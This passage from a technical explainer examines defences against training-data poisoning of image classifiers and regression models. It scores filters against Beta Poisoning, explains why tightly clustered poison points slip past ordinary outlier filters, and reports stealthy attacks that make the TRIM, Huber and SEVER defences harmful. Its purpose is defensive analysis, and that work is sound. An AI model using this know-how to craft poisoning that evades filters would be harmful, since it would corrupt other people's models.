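| NCC | 0.545 / 1.0 | 0.619 / 0.980 | 0.393 / 0.950 | 0.556 |
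| CBD | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.952 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.983 | 0.992 |
| MDT | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.983 / 0.983 | 0.983 |

KPB and MDT made no mistakes on MNIST or CIFAR-10. NCC found nearly all the poison points, but on MNIST almost half of the samples it flagged were genuine.

The CIFAR-100 scores of all four filters fit a dataset of 300 clean images and 60 poison points. Assuming those sizes, KPB missed two poison points, CBD missed one, and MDT missed one and flagged one clean image. These three filters differ by only one or two images, which is too few to rank them. NCC missed three poison points and flagged 88 clean images, almost a third of the clean data.

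These counts also suggest that "20%" means 20% of the clean data. Sixty poison points among 360 samples are 16.7% of the final training set, slightly less than in the timing tests of Cinà and colleagues. For NCC, the workable neighbourhood would be about 60 to 120 samples, but the default of 10% gives 36. The high recall must therefore come from a much larger neighbourhood than the default, unless real images behave very differently from the simplified class.

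Gulciftci and Gursoy did not report how accurate a classifier is after it trains on the filtered data. Even NCC might be useful by that measure. On CIFAR-100 it would leave 212 clean images and three poison points, which would reduce the poisoning rate from 16.7% to 1.4%. But the 88 clean images it discards are not a random selection, and a classifier may need unusual images and those near the boundary more than typical ones.

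### What the defender has to know

The scores are the best each filter achieved, because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy. To compute that accuracy, they had to know which samples were poison, and a real defender doesn't know this.

Choosing a threshold is a fairly small problem for KPB and MDT, because a wide range of thresholds works well and the range was the same for two quite different datasets. A defender could also run Beta Poisoning on trusted data, which takes seconds, and see which thresholds detect the resulting points. This would give reasonable settings against an attacker who uses the standard program. NCC needs much more careful tuning, because the right neighbourhood size depends on how many poison points the attacker added.

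A defender using CBD or MDT must also know the target class. With two classes, the defender can run MDT twice, once for each possible target. The run with the wrong target checks for samples labelled "four" near the mean of the samples labelled "zero". The poison points pull that mean towards the fours, but in the simplified class every genuine four still lies at least 5.9 away from it, so a threshold of 5 flags nothing. With ten classes, the defender would have to compare each sample with the means of nine other classes, and similar classes could cause false alarms.

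Running CBD in both directions works less well. CBD always flags the group nearest to the mean, unless the elbow method finds only one group. In the wrong direction, or when the training set contains no poison, that group consists of genuine samples. CBD can therefore help a defender who already knows that an attack has taken place, but it is a poor way to detect one. KPB and MDT can return an empty list. The published tests include only poisoned datasets, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for clean ones.

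Gulciftci and Gursoy leave attacks designed to evade the filters for future work, along with the question of whether the filters detect other kinds of poisoning. The perfect scores therefore apply to an attacker who runs the standard program and does not try to avoid detection.

### A trained detector

A defender can also train a second classifier, called a discriminator, to tell poison points from genuine samples. Gürsoy and colleagues (2022) developed one for Beta Poisoning that identified poison samples with 99% accuracy on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10.

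Accuracy can make a detector look better than it is. If a fifth of the data is poison, a detector that flags nothing is 80% accurate. An accuracy of 93% means 35 mistakes in a set of 500 samples, and it matters whether those are missed poison points or genuine images wrongly flagged. NCC was almost 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, although more than a third of the images it flagged were genuine.

KPB and MDT later did better on the same two datasets with much simpler rules, but the comparison is only rough because their settings were tuned. A discriminator can learn its own rule from examples, which would help if the poison points differ from genuine samples in a way nobody has thought of. However, it needs examples of the attack, and it may not recognise poison points that look different from those examples.

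### Why ordinary outlier filters miss a tight cluster

Many general-purpose filters rely on poison points being unusual. One common type removes samples that are far from their nearest neighbours, which is the opposite of what KPB does. This would do harm against Beta Poisoning. In the simplified class, poison points are 2.2 from their nearest neighbours and genuine fours are 6.1 from theirs, so the filter would discard the fours first and keep the poison.

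Another type removes samples that are far from the mean of their labelled class. The poison points are labelled "zero" but lie among the fours, so this seems more promising, although they also shift the mean. If 100 poison points join 200 genuine zeros, the mean of the samples labelled "zero" moves a third of the way towards the fours. Genuine zeros are spread widely around their old mean, while the poison points are close together. In the simplified class, the two original class means would have to be about 10 apart before the poison points were farther from the new mean than the genuine zeros. That is more than the distance between two typical images of the same digit.

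Tight clusters can also appear in other attacks on linear classifiers, because clustering the poison points does not weaken the attack. For two-class SVMs and logistic regression, a theorem shows that an attacker who can produce a classifier with some set of poison points can produce the same classifier with no more points, placed at only two positions, one for each label. The theorem assumes that the permitted region for each class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its points. It also allows fractional copies of a point, which makes little difference when there are many.

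For an SVM, the main step of the proof is to replace poison points with copies of their average. As described earlier, the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training points, and each point inside the empty strip or on the wrong side pulls with the full force C. If m poison points of this kind share a label, together they contribute C times the sum of their positions. Replacing them with m copies of their average leaves both that sum and the total pull on the constant b unchanged. Since the score of an average is the average of the scores, the copies also lie inside the strip or on the wrong side. All the conditions for the SVM's solution still hold, so training gives the same classifier. Poison points with no pull can be left out, and for points exactly on the edge of the strip the proof uses a weighted average.

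In the earlier example on a line, two poison points at 2 with the label B move the SVM's boundary from 0 to 1. Poison points at 1.5 and 2.5 have the same effect. All Beta Poisoning points carry the same label, so in principle one distinct position would be enough.

A filter that looks only for isolated samples therefore misses a family of effective attacks, so it makes sense to search for suspiciously dense groups too. KPB alone isn't sufficient either, because the poison points of ordinary label flipping are no closer together than other samples.

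### Filters that remove the wrong samples

Some defences score a sample by how badly the trained model fits it, on the assumption that the model fits genuine samples well and poison points badly. The six samples on a line show how this assumption can fail. The table gives the hinge losses after the SVM has trained on all the data, including the poison.

| Poison points at 2 | Loss of each poison point | Largest loss of a genuine sample |
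|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

With one or two poison points, a filter that removes the samples with the largest losses removes the poison. With three, only the genuine A samples have a loss, so a filter set to remove the correct number of samples would delete all of class A and keep all the poison.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, observed failures of this kind in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. They used four datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices, and household appliance energy use. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and can adjust the balance between causing damage and avoiding detection.

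Each defence was measured by its gain, the percentage by which it reduces the poisoned model's error. If poisoning raises the error to 0.10 and a defence lowers it to 0.08, the gain is 20%. If the defence instead raises it further, to 0.12, the gain is −20%.

They first tested three established defences:

- TRIM repeatedly trains on the part of the data that the model fits best.
- Huber regression limits the influence of large errors.
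- SEVER removes samples whose gradients stand out.

Most of these defences had a negative gain against the attacks that put the most weight on avoiding detection, and some also had a negative gain against attacks that put no weight on this. The defences helped when poison made up a small share of the data, for example below 15%, and did harm at higher shares. In a small artificial example, TRIM began to miss poison points when their share reached about 24%, even though it was given their exact number.

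Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest the same cause as in the example on a line. With enough poison, the model moves so far towards it that genuine points have larger errors than the poison. Their defence, BayesClean, uses a form of linear regression that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Poison that conflicts with the clean data increases this uncertainty. BayesClean removes points whose errors are too large relative to the uncertainty, so it doesn't need to know how many poison points there are.

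BayesClean gave a more stable gain than most other defences and outperformed most of them once the share of poison exceeded roughly 20–30%. DUTI, which uses a small set of trusted samples to find the training points that cause errors, also did well in general, though not on the Boston data. All the defences were less effective for neural networks than for linear models.

The study doesn't cover classification, Beta Poisoning or the four filters above, so its figures don't apply to them. But the poisoning rate in the Beta Poisoning tests is in the range where several of the defences it tested began to fail. A defender with some trusted data can guard against a harmful filter by training one classifier with the filter and one without, and comparing their accuracy on that data.

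### Stronger regularisation

A defender who can't identify the poison points can still try to limit their influence. In experiments by Cinà and colleagues, stronger regularisation (a smaller C) weakened Beta Poisoning but didn't stop it.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied how a defender should set regularisation strength. They attacked logistic regression and small neural networks on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each training set had 5,000 images, of which the attacker replaced up to 35%. The attacker solved the bilevel problem with full knowledge of the victim, and was therefore much stronger than a Beta Poisoning attacker.

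For logistic regression they compared four choices:

- Without regularisation, the attacks were very effective.
- A strength chosen for the best results on clean data gave little protection.
- A very high fixed strength limited the damage, but it made the classifier less accurate when there was no attack, especially on CIFAR-10.
- A strength chosen with a small trusted validation set gave good accuracy without an attack and only a moderate increase in error with one.

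In the last case, the chosen regularisation strength increased with the amount of poison and then levelled off, so no single value could have suited every situation. The trusted sets contained 500 images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. A larger set wasn't always better, partly because this attacker could also use the trusted images to design the attack. Regularisation made an even bigger difference for the neural networks, which give an attacker more freedom to reshape the boundary.

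For a linear classifier, a defender can similarly train with several values of C and keep the one with the highest accuracy on trusted images. Choosing C by accuracy on images from the contaminated training set would be risky, because some of them may be poison points, and a classifier that learned their false labels would score higher for reproducing them.

Nobody has systematically tested how much a smaller C would help against Beta Poisoning. Based on the small models from earlier, it would probably reduce the damage but not remove it.

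Strong regularisation may also make outlier filters less effective. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite other researchers' results on linear SVMs which suggest that this sometimes happens, but they note that those results assume a different kind of attacker and can't be compared directly with their own. A defender who combines the two measures should therefore choose C again after filtering.
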